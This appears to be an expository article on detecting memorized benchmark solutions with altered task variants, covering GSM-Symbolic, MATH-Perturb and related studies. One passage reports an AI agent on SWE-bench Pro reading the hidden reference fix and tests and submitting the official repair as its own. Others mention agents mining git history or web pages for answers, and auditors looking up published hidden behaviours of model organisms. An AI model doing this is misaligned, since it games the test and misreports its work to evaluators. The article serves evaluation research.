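# Perturbed and regenerated task variants as a test for memorized solutions

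## Memorized solutions and task variants

Researchers measure AI systems' abilities mostly with benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with known answers. A high score should reflect skill, but a system can also score well because it has seen the tasks and answers before. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone. One common check is to alter the tasks slightly and test the system again.

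*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of altered school arithmetic problems. In an example from the paper, a call from a phone booth costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, and the question is how much a 60-minute call costs. The first ten minutes cost 6 dollars and the other fifty cost 25, so the answer is 31 dollars. If the figures are changed to 70 cents a minute for the first 20 minutes, 40 cents a minute after that, and a 50-minute call, the same steps give 14 dollars plus 12, or 26.

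A solver that works the problem out answers 31 to the original and 26 to the altered copy. A solver that has memorized the original problem and its answer also answers 31 to the original, so the two can't be told apart on that problem. On the altered copy, the second solver answers 31 again if it recognizes the problem despite the new numbers, and guesses if it doesn't.

### What a solver can look up

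Lookup means recalling or retrieving an answer instead of working it out from the task as given. The solver that repeats 31 has looked up a stored answer. Most people mean this when they say that a model has memorized a benchmark. Changing the numbers in the task is a good way to detect it, because the old answer is then wrong.

A solver can also memorize the solution procedure, which is to multiply the first price by the first stretch of minutes, multiply the second price by the remaining minutes, and add the results. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) separates procedural knowledge, such as solution plans and ways of breaking a problem into parts, from factual knowledge, such as definitions and theorems. A memorized procedure still works when the numbers change, so the solver gets the correct answer, 26, and the altered copy doesn't show whether the procedure was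 memorized.

It is debatable whether applying a stored procedure counts as lookup, since much of schooling consists of storing procedures. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe two extremes in how a model uses its training documents. It can rely heavily on a few documents that contain the information it needs, or it can take a little from each of many documents, with the same documents helping it on many different questions. They count the second pattern as generalization. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, raise a different concern, that a model may memorize a technique and apply it without judging whether it still fits.

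A solver that recalls a procedure has worked out the answer if it first checks that the procedure suits the problem, but has looked it up if it runs the procedure because the problem looks familiar. Both solvers give the same output when the procedure fits, so telling them apart requires changing the problem's structure. Suppose the altered phone call also has a third price of 20 cents a minute after the first 40 minutes. The correct cost is now 14 plus 8 plus 2, or 24 dollars, but the old two-price routine still gives 26.

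| Version of the problem | Works it out | Recalls the answer | Runs the old procedure unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| New numbers | 26 | 31 | 26 |
| New numbers and a third price | 24 | 31 | 26 |

These types are idealized, and a real model may mix them or make arithmetic mistakes, but the bottom row is the only one in which all three give different answers. Huang and colleagues build their benchmark around this difference. In their terms, a simple perturbation leaves the original method usable, and a hard perturbation is a small edit that makes it fail. In one of their problems, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10 in 120, or 1/12. The hard version puts the presenters in an order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the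 third. The second presenter must now sit between the other two, so the chance falls to 1/36, while repeating the original count still gives 1/12.

In the remaining form of lookup, an agent, meaning a model that acts in steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser, can fetch the answer during the task without having memorized it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent working on a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs. It had to repair a connection fault in Ansible, a program for administering computers, and could read the files containing the correct repair and the hidden tests. It ran the tests, confirmed that its source files matched the correct ones byte for byte, and submitted the official repair as its own. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes another way to find answers in the same benchmark.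 The code's version history can still contain changes made after the task's starting point, and an ordinary command displays them.

Agents can also find benchmark material through web search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades such cases by severity. In the mildest case, a search returns links to the benchmark itself, which suggests that the agent has shifted from researching the subject to looking for the test. A more serious case is a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. In the worst case, one page contains both the question and the answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

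Whether changing a task's numbers exposes a fetched answer depends on where the answer is stored. A web page that gives 31 dollars as the answer to the original phone call problem doesn't help with the altered one. If the page also shows the working, the agent can apply the method to the new figures, in which case it has fetched a procedure. Whoever alters a programming task must also prepare a new reference solution, and if that solution goes into the same readable folder, the agent can copy it as easily as it copied the old one. Preventing this requires moving the file out of the agent's reach.

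### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Lookup is a way of arriving at an answer, and either can occur without the other. A model whose training data included the phone problem may still calculate the answer. The agent in the Ansible case looked up its answer, and would have done so even if its training data had been uncontaminated. Wang and colleagues use the term "search-time contamination" for what is, under these definitions, lookup without contamination.

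Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. This includes a paraphrase of the test item, an answer without its question, or an item with extra material around it. They exclude general knowledge of the language, training on other examples of the same kind of task, and test questions that appear without their answers, though some researchers do count such questions.

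The exclusion of practice matters more here. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which one model has seen three problems in the style of a school arithmetic benchmark and another has seen ten thousand. The next problem may require real multi-step work from the first model, but it can be almost automatic for the second. The paper calls familiarity from a benchmark's own practice examples task contamination, and treats the presence of the test items themselves as a separate and more severe condition. Under the narrower definition, which counts only test items, the second model is uncontaminated, and a search of its training data for those items would not find them. It may still have a stored procedure that it could run without checking.

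### Variants and how researchers make them

A variant is a changed version of a task that is meant to require the same skill. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes renumbered variants as tasks with new content and the same structure, for which the makers recompute both the solution steps and the answer.

To produce many variants, researchers write a template, which is a task with some of its values replaced by variables, together with rules for filling them and computing the new answer. For the phone call, let *p* be the first price, *t* the number of minutes at that price, *q* the second price and *T* the length of the call. Then

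cost = *p* × *t* + *q* × (*T* − *t*).

Each choice of values for the variables gives one concrete task, called an instance. The original is the instance with prices of 60 and 50 cents, a change of price after 10 minutes and a 60-minute call. The rules have to include conditions as well as a formula. The price drops in the problem, so *q* must be smaller than *p*. The call must also continue past the price change. Otherwise the template could produce an 8-minute call with a price change after 10 minutes. The formula would then give 5 dollars, because it would count minus two minutes at the lower rate, and the correct answer of 4.80 would be marked wrong. Conditions can also keep the answers as simple as the originals. In school problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues often require that one number divide another so that the result is a whole number.

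Procedural generation takes this further by using a program to produce task instances from a random seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices. A new seed usually gives a new instance. The program can vary much more than a few figures. For example, Procgen is a set of simple video games in which a program generates new levels for each seed.

An answer-changing variant has a different correct answer from the original, while an answer-preserving variant has the same one. For example, the call still costs 31 dollars if the phone is moved from a booth to a hotel room. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how models should respond to each type. When an edit alters the meaning of a question, a model that reasons should change its answer, but a model that relies on memory may well keep the old one. When an edit only rewords the question,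 the reasoning model should remain correct, but the memorizing model may fail because the text no longer matches what it memorized.

Rewording is therefore the weaker test, because a model that recognizes the reworded problem still gets full marks for its stored answer. When a variant changes the correct answer, the stored answer is marked wrong. The error is also informative, since answering 31 to the altered phone problem suggests recall much more strongly than answering 27 would. For this reason, Huang and colleagues changed the answer in all their altered problems, and they kept the edits as small as they could so that the text would still prompt recall.

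The usual summary figure is the variant gap, which is accuracy on the original tasks minus accuracy on their variants. A system that solves 90 of 100 originals and 80 of 100 variants has a gap of 10 percentage points.

### Testbeds with a planted answer

Lookup also threatens tests used in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment researchers want methods that can discover unwanted behavior in a model, but when that behavior arises naturally, nobody has a known answer to check a method's findings against. So researchers build alignment testbeds, which are environments with a known answer where they try out methods for finding or fixing unwanted model behavior. The known answer, called the planted property, is the behavior, rule, trigger or flaw that the makers put in and the investigator must find.

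The model under investigation is often a model organism, which researchers have deliberately trained to show a particular unwanted or unusual behavior so that it can be studied. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) splits such a behavior into a trigger, the context that brings it out, and a reaction, what the model then does. One of the paper's model organisms brings up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. An investigator who does not know this can question the model or examine its internal activity, and then names the behavior. The researchers can check the answer because they know what they trained the model to do.

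*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides models with hidden behaviors for an investigating agent to identify, and the paper lists all 14 behaviors. One of the models becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. An agent without prior knowledge might complain to it about a broken chair, notice some odd indignation, and then test it with a complaint about a toaster. An agent that knows the paper, from its training data or from a web search, can instead check which behavior on the list fits. It may well name the right one, but that success would be weak evidence of how well it could identify an unpublished behavior.

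The obvious fix is to change the answer, which worked for the phone call example. Here that means planting a different behavior, which is less straightforward than changing prices. A formula gives the correct answer for new prices, but a new behavior requires another round of training, after which the model may show the behavior more or less often than before. The new behavior may also be easier to notice. An investigator could overlook mentions of submarines for a while because they belong in talk about the military, but would notice sooner if the model brought up lighthouses in the same conversations.

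The value of variants as a test depends on two remaining questions. The first is whether a lower score on variants reveals lookup. The variant gap measures lookup only if the system could work out the variants as often as the originals, and new numbers can make a problem harder even for a solver that never looked anything up. A system with no gap may still have used a stored procedure or read an answer file, since both still work when the numbers change. The second question is what the makers of an alignment testbed can vary (names, triggers, reactions or the training run itself) without changing the task the investigator has to solve.

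## When a variant is still the same task

A fall in score on variants points to lookup only if the variants are still the same task. This can mean that they have the same solution steps, require the same skill, or are as difficult as the original for a solver with no memory of it. A variant that meets one of these criteria usually meets the others, but small changes to the phone call problem can produce variants that meet only some of them.

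Suppose the call costs 67 cents a minute for the first 17 minutes and 43 cents a minute after that, and lasts 53 minutes. The steps are the same as before: 17 minutes at 67 cents cost 11.39 dollars, 36 minutes at 43 cents cost 15.48, and the total is 26.87. But the arithmetic is much harder than in the original, where the two products were 6 and 25. The problem therefore depends more on skill at multiplication, since a pupil who understands the tariff can still get 17 times 67 wrong.

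If the original prices stay the same but the call lasts 8 minutes, a single multiplication gives 4.80 dollars. The steps differ and the problem is easier, but it still tests whether the solver can read a two-part tariff. Alternatively, the problem could give the cost, 31 dollars, and ask how long the call lasted. The solver subtracts 6 dollars for the first ten minutes, divides the remaining 25 dollars by 50 cents, and adds the resulting 50 minutes to the first ten. The steps are reversed, but the skill and the difficulty stay roughly the same.

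The writer of a template can guarantee that every variant requires the same steps, because the template contains them. Whether the variants require the same skill depends on what the task is supposed to test. Whether they are equally difficult has to be measured, and the meaning of the variant gap depends on the result. If the variants are harder, part of the gap comes from the added difficulty and would appear even if the system had not looked anything up.

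### Radicals and incidentals

Exam writers who generate questions automatically face the same problem, because candidates who receive different questions should still have equal chances. Gierl, Zhou and Alves, in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, distinguish radicals, which are deep features that alter a question's difficulty, from incidentals, which are surface features that don't. A generator that changes only incidentals produces isomorphic questions. If it also changes a radical, the questions differ in difficulty and may no longer measure the same set of abilities. (Gierl and colleagues use "variants" only for questions that differ in a radical, which is narrower than the sense used here.)

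In the phone problem, the caller's name is presumably an incidental and the number of price bands is a radical. The prices could be either, since changing 60 cents to 70 hardly affects difficulty but changing it to 67 does. We can only classify such features using data from solvers.

Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analyzed such data for more than 300 question generators from four university science and engineering courses. In most cases, the choice of parameters had no significant effect on difficulty. This is reassuring about templates that teachers write for their own students, but there can be exceptions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two questions are equally hard. The study also tested only students, and a language model may have trouble with numbers that don't make a question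 harder for them.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Psychologists have shown how much puzzles with the same logic can differ in difficulty. Their main example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The solver moves one disk at a time, can take only the top disk from a peg, and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The researchers rewrote this puzzle as stories about three monsters holding globes. In the Monster Move version, the monsters pass the globes to one another. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger one, and no monster may receive a globe while holding a larger one. In the Monster Change version, each monster keeps its globe but changes its size, under rules that correspond to those of the disk puzzle. Psychologists call such logically equivalent versions isomorphs.

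Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared a range of isomorphs in 1985. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original disk puzzle. Hayes and Simon had earlier found that Monster Change took about twice as long as Monster Move. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) gives Hayes and Simon's average times from 1977 as under two minutes for the disk puzzle and about half an hour for Monster Change.

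Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference mainly to working memory. To compare globes that two monsters hold, a solver has to keep one globe in mind. In Monster Change, the solver must also imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it. This adds an item to remember for every move, and there is more to remember when the solver tries to plan two moves ahead. People therefore make many slow moves that bring them no closer to the goal. Once they know the rules well enough to plan pairs of moves, they finish in about a minute, whichever version they have.

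Lewis and Spoor doubt that memory is the main obstacle. They think people struggle with Monster Change because real objects don't change size, which makes the moves hard to imagine. In their experiment, students who could change the globes by clicking on a screen took 23 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for students with pencil and paper, though the screen did not help with the disks. The globe groups had only ten and six students, but the result suggests that the way a task is displayed can be a radical.

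Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave people twelve problems in each of three isomorphic versions: the disks, Monster Move and a story about stripping paint. Monster Move was the hardest and the disks were the easiest, even though the presentation was standardized. Practice on one version made people faster at the others, except for the disks, which were easy from the start. This transfer suggests that the versions require a common skill, though only 2 of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions had in common.

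None of these explanations involves remembering a published solution. But suppose an examiner used the disk puzzle as the original task and Monster Change as its variant, with a five-minute limit. Many people would solve the original and fail the variant, and the examiner could easily conclude that they had memorized the original.

### Simple and hard perturbations

Huang and colleagues created MATH-Perturb to compare variants that keep the solution method with variants that break it. They started from 279 problems at the highest difficulty level of MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard perturbation of each problem.

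One of the originals asks for the range of the function *y* = (*x*² + 3*x* + 2)/(*x* + 1), which is all the values *y* can take. The numerator equals (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2), so the fraction reduces to *x* + 2. Since *x* can't be −1, *y* can't be 1, and the range is every number except 1. The simple perturbation changes the denominator to *x* + 2. The same steps reduce the fraction to *x* + 1 and give a range of every number except −1.

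The hard perturbation has only *x* in the denominator, so nothing cancels. The function becomes *y* = *x* + 3 + 2/*x*, which never takes a value between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2 (about 0.17 and 5.83). GPT-4o followed the old routine, found that *x* can't be 0, and answered that the range is every number except 0.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all of which are now old. The table gives the accuracy of five of them in percent.

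| Model | Original | Simple perturbation | Hard perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard perturbations than on the originals. The paper's headline drops, 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, are from the simple perturbations to the hard ones. The drops from the originals to the hard perturbations are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

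These drops don't measure misapplied procedures alone, because the annotators were told to make the hard versions require deeper understanding and harder techniques. A solver that had never seen MATH would presumably do worse on them too. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of 20 errors on problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They estimated that memorization caused 40% of the errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example when a model kept assuming a condition that the new problem had dropped. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the errors had other causes. For all but three models, repeating the original answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions.

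Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its worked solution into the prompt. This lowered GPT-4o's error rate on the simple versions from 38.0% to 22.9%, as expected if the old method still works. On the hard versions, the worked solution fixed errors on 14.7% of the problems but introduced new errors on 11.1%, so the error rate fell only from 60.6% to 57.0%.

The simple versions seem closer to the originals in difficulty. Some evidence comes from comparing MATH's training problems, which developers can use to train models, with its test problems, which they should leave out. When the annotators altered the problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 45% to 35% on the training problems but rose from 24% to 26% on the test problems. If the alterations had made problems harder in general, accuracy should have fallen on both, so familiarity with the training problems is the likelier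 explanation. The results for other models are less clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points on the test problems, or 8 problems out of 115, which could be due to chance, contamination with test problems, or slightly harder variants.

### Harder instances from the same template

Even when a template fixes the solution steps, some of its instances are harder than others. One GSM-Symbolic template is a question about how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some food. In one permitted instance, she peels 10 shrimp a minute, sautés 50 in 10 minutes, and has 100 to prepare. Peeling takes 10 minutes and the two batches take 20, so the answer is 30 minutes. In another, she peels 14 a minute, sautés 35 in 19 minutes, and has 140 to prepare. Peeling again takes 10 minutes, but the four batches take 76, so the answer is 86 minutes. The second calculation follows the same steps but is more error-prone.

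Researchers usually draw instances from a template at random. In *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) instead search for the instances that are hardest for a given model.

To do this, they need a measure of difficulty. They first collect up to 200 correct responses that the model gives to other instances of the same template. For each response, they average the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it writes. They then describe these averages by their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together. If a new response has the average hidden state **H**, its difficulty score is

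(**H** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**H** − μ).

This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the typical correct response. It gives more weight to departures in directions where correct responses hardly vary. Responses that depart from the usual solution should therefore score higher than those that follow it. On GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response by Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than a correct one from the same template in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

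The search starts with one instance and swaps single values for others that the template permits, adding some random instances so that it doesn't get stuck. A low-compute estimate based on the question's text narrows the candidates, and the model then answers the remaining ones. The search keeps the 16 instances with the highest scores and repeats these steps, for 15 rounds in all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median accuracy on the instances it kept was zero after six rounds.

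Mondorf and colleagues compared all the instances the search explored with an equal number of random ones. Relative to the original problems, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy dropped by 17.6% on the searched instances and by 9.7% on the random ones. The drops for Qwen 2.5 72B were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust model, with a drop of 2.3% on the searched instances, but it got only 42% right on the hardest 5% of those.

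Mondorf and colleagues suggest that superficial cues and possibly contamination contribute to these drops. But the random and searched instances are both new and have the same solution steps, so memory of the original can't easily explain why Qwen's drop is four times larger on one set than on the other. Ordinary difficulty better explains most of that difference. In the responses Mondorf and colleagues examined, instances with medium difficulty scores typically led to minor arithmetic errors, while those with the highest scores were often associated with severe failures.

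Their training experiment is consistent with this explanation. They took instances that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong, trained one copy of the model on the hardest third and another on the easiest third, and tested both on other instances of the same templates. Accuracy rose from 69% to 83% after training on the hardest instances, but only to 73% after training on the easiest, although the solution steps were the same.

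In this method, "difficult" means difficult for the model being tested. The score comes from that model's own response, so a high score partly reflects its failure, and the same instance may be easy for another model or for a person. A variant gap from such a search measures how badly a model can do within a template. It isn't comparable with a gap from random instances, and it is even less suitable as an estimate of lookup.

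### Analogies in a permuted alphabet

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a variant requires the same skill at all. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defend their earlier finding that language models can solve many kinds of text-based analogy problems without being given examples. One kind uses strings of letters. If a b c changes to a b d, what does j k l change to? The answer is j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

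Training data contain the alphabet many times, so critics suspected that models were relying on familiar sequences. *Response* (2023) presents modified letter-string problems, including some with larger intervals between letters, which are less likely to occur in training data. The researchers gave the problems to people and GPT-3, and concluded that the evidence may not support the original claims about GPT-3's reasoning. They used the human results only to confirm that the new problems were valid.

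Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), changed the order of the alphabet. If e and m swap places, the letter after l is e, so j k l changes to j k e, but a solver that uses the ordinary alphabet still answers j k m. Lewis and Mitchell permuted up to 20 letters, and in some problems they used an alphabet of symbols. They tested people and several GPT models, with 420 or 490 samples for each data point in the letter problems, and checked whether the solvers understood the fictional alphabet. They interpret the models' drop in accuracy as a lack of general analogical ability.

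Webb and colleagues object that permuting the alphabet adds counting to the task. A solver that knows the ordinary alphabet can recall what comes after l. With a permuted alphabet, it has to find l in an unfamiliar list and move along from there, counting the places if the letters are several apart. A model that counts badly could therefore understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

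If people do well on the permuted problems, the problems are valid and not too hard for people. But a variant that is as easy as the original for people could still be much harder for a model. The Tower of Hanoi isomorphs differ in difficulty because of particular human limitations, and models may have different ones.

The two explanations make different predictions. If counting is the obstacle, a model should make more errors the further it has to count, and its accuracy should recover when it can use a program to count. If the model doesn't understand the analogy, neither the counting distance nor the program should make much difference. Webb and colleagues present evidence that language models can also generalize to the permuted problems. If so, the failures that Lewis and Mitchell observed don't show that the ability is absent, though they may show that it is fragile.

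The permuted alphabet is a flawed test for lookup because, as Webb and colleagues point out, it changes both how familiar the sequence is and how much counting the solver must do. A better comparison would require the same amount of counting in both alphabets, for example by using letters five places apart.

### Instances with no solution

A generator can also produce instances that have no solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of reasoning models by researchers at Apple, used River Crossing puzzles of increasing size, and critics showed that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, five pairs can cross but six can't.

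The proof for six pairs is short. If there are any agents on a bank, every actor there needs their own agent, so the actors can't outnumber the agents. When the agents are split between the banks, this applies to both, so each bank must have equal numbers of actors and agents. The agents have to be split at some point, because the boat can't take all six at once.

The trip that first splits the agents between the banks takes at most three of them, so at least three pairs remain on the starting bank. The boat must then bring back exactly one pair to keep the numbers equal, which leaves at least four pairs on the starting bank. The only alternative is for all the agents on the far bank to return, which undoes the split. The next trip across can again take only one pair. To finish, all the remaining agents must leave the starting bank in one trip, which requires at most three of them to be there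 with the boat, but at least four are there whenever the boat is.

A grader that accepts only a list of moves marks every answer to an impossible puzzle as wrong, including a correct statement that no solution exists. Accuracy then falls to zero at six pairs, however well the solver reasons. The makers of a generator can prevent this by running an exhaustive solver on each instance before they use it. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat have only 8,192 combinations of positions, which a computer can check almost instantly.

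A solvable instance can still pose a different task. In EngTrace, a collection of templates for engineering problems, Mondorf and colleagues found templates in which the value of one variable changed the solution structure. Depending on that value, the problem might be to find the largest load a rod can bear or how far the rod stretches under a given load. They split such templates so that every instance of a resulting template had the same solution structure.

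The answer key needs checking as well. In MATH-Perturb, a second annotator checked each altered problem, and Huang and colleagues reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the key. Reviewing disagreements finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses any that the model and the annotator share. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, a figure in the first version of the paper gives the range of the original function above as every number except −1. The range is actually every number except 1, and −1 is the value that *x* can't take.

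## Symbolic templates: GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

GSM-Symbolic, the source of the phone call problem, is probably the best-known set of variants made from templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues derived it from GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,800 school word problems that require only basic arithmetic. They reported in 2024 that most language models scored lower on the new instances than on the original problems. Researchers still cite this result, as Mondorf and colleagues did in May 2026 when they wrote that symbolic templates can reveal scores inflated by contamination. However, statistical re-analyses have found that the evidence for a drop is much weaker than it first appeared.

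### Building a template

In one GSM8K problem, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew to play with. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls came in the tube? The other toys add up to 48, so the answer is 14.

To turn this into a template, the writer first marks the parts that can change: the woman's name, the numbers of blocks (*x*), animals (*y*) and rings (*z*), and the total. The next step is to set ranges. In the published template, *x*, *y* and *z* lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. The numbers also have to fit together, so *x* + *y* + *z* plus the answer must equal the total. A program then draws values that meet these requirements, and the correct answer is

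answer = total − (*x* + *y* + *z*).

In one instance, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a tube of balls. She has 238 toys in total, so the tube contains 238 − (71 + 47 + 30) = 90 balls.

Problems that involve division need stricter conditions. In one template, a cook has 60 to 200 pieces of food to prepare, in steps of ten. She peels 4 to 15 pieces a minute and sautés them in batches of 20 to 50, in steps of five. Each batch takes 5 to 20 minutes. The peeling rate and the batch size must both divide the number of pieces evenly, and only 2,096 of the 20,160 possible combinations meet both conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they had to widen their ranges slightly because so many values fail such conditions.

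GSM-Symbolic used a program to confirm that no original value remained in a template's text, that the original values met all the conditions, and that the formula reproduced the original answer. The researchers also read ten random instances of each template. After testing the models, they reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since such a question may have a faulty answer key.

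None of these checks ensures that the instances are as easy as the original. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the toys template can't produce the problem it came from, because the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside its ranges. Every instance has a three-digit total and an answer at least six times as large as the original.

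### Functional MATH

Earlier that year, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) had applied the same idea to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote each problem as three short programs: one draws the inputs from a random seed, one writes the question, and one computes the answer. They call the full set of instances from one seed a snapshot and planned to publish three new snapshots every quarter while keeping the programs private.

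One of the original problems asks for the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly arranged. For a word of *n* letters with two E's, this probability is (*n* − 2)/*n*, so the answer is 5/7. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a string of 6 to 16 random letters that contains exactly two E's. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new instances. It may have remembered the original, but it may also have miscounted the letters in the new strings. Letters are harder to count in a long random string than in a familiar word, especially for a language model, which reads text in chunks that often contain several letters.

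Srivastava and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems, including all those their 13 models had solved in the original form. They reported "reasoning gaps" of 58% to 80% and warned that better prompting would probably reduce them. A reasoning gap is the percentage by which a model's score falls below its score on the originals when it gets credit for a problem only if it solves the original and all three snapshots. It is therefore a different measure from a variant gap.

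Such a gap can be large even if the model has memorized nothing. Suppose a model solves every version of every problem with the same probability *p*, independently of the other versions. Its score on the originals is *p*, its score for solving all four versions is *p*⁴, and its reasoning gap is 1 − *p*³. With *p* = 0.75 the gap is 58%, and with *p* = 0.58 it is 80%, although the variant gap is zero in both cases. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the gap smaller. Still, Srivastava and colleagues don't account for ordinary unreliability when they interpret a gap of 0 as true reasoning and 100 as full memorization.

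They also found errors in MATH's published answers, which provide a different kind of evidence of memorization. One problem asks for all solutions of √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2, which are −2 and 1, but the published answer is only 1. Some models gave answers that matched wrong ones like this, and the matches disappeared on corrected new instances. A model might make this mistake by itself by wrongly discarding −2, but repeating a published error suggests memorization more strongly than giving a correct answer does.

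### Scores on GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 100 templates and drew 50 instances from each, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, including open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original problems was above the centre of the 50 variant scores. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88% of the originals and an average of 82.1% of the variants. GPT-4o's scores were nearly the same, at 95% and 94.9%.

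Scores on the best and worst variant sets also differed by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini and by more than 12 for Gemma 2 9B. When only the names of people, foods and places changed, scores varied less than when the numbers changed, and the original score was close to the centre of the variant scores. Scores fell further when the numbers changed, and further still when both names and numbers changed.

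Memorized answers would produce this pattern, because a stored answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers change. But a model that calculates less reliably with larger numbers would also produce it, even without having memorized anything.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed the number of clauses in the questions. The table shows the phone-call question at each level, with the average accuracy of three models in percent.

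| Version | Cost of a 60-minute call | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clause removed: a single price | $36 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic: two prices | $31 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| One clause added: 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes | $24 | 64.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Two clauses added: also 25% off bills over $10 | $18 | 44.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

Accuracy fell faster with each added clause for most models, though not for o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this consistent with pattern matching, since the number of steps grows only linearly. But they acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add one step. The single-price call takes one multiplication, while the two-price call takes two multiplications, a subtraction and an addition. The discount adds a comparison and a percentage calculation. Clauses can therefore differ in how many chances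 for error they add and in how hard the added steps are.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds remarks that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated last year's bill instead.

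Mirzadeh and colleagues report the largest drop, over 65%, for Phi-3-mini, which fell from 85% on the originals to 18%. Changing only the names and numbers had lowered its score to 80.7%, so most of the drop came from the added remarks. Even o1-preview fell to 77.4%. Putting eight solved instances of the same question in the prompt didn't help several models, although these showed exactly which steps were needed. But some models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved considerably.

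Mirzadeh and colleagues treat only one of these results, the gap between original and variant scores, as a possible sign of contamination. They base their claim that models lack genuine logical reasoning on the variation between sets, the sensitivity to numbers, and the effects of added clauses and irrelevant remarks. Contamination and poor reasoning need separate evidence, because a model could have memorized the test and still reason well, or it could reason badly about problems it has never seen. The kiwi mistake can't be a recalled answer, because the remark about small kiwis was new. The model may instead have applied a memorized procedure, such as using every number in the question, without checking that it fitted.

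### How much could be chance

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model solves each of *n* problems with probability *p*, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy on 100 problems this is 4 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard formulas like this one give error bars that are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, the formula gives an error of zero for a model that solves all 100 problems.

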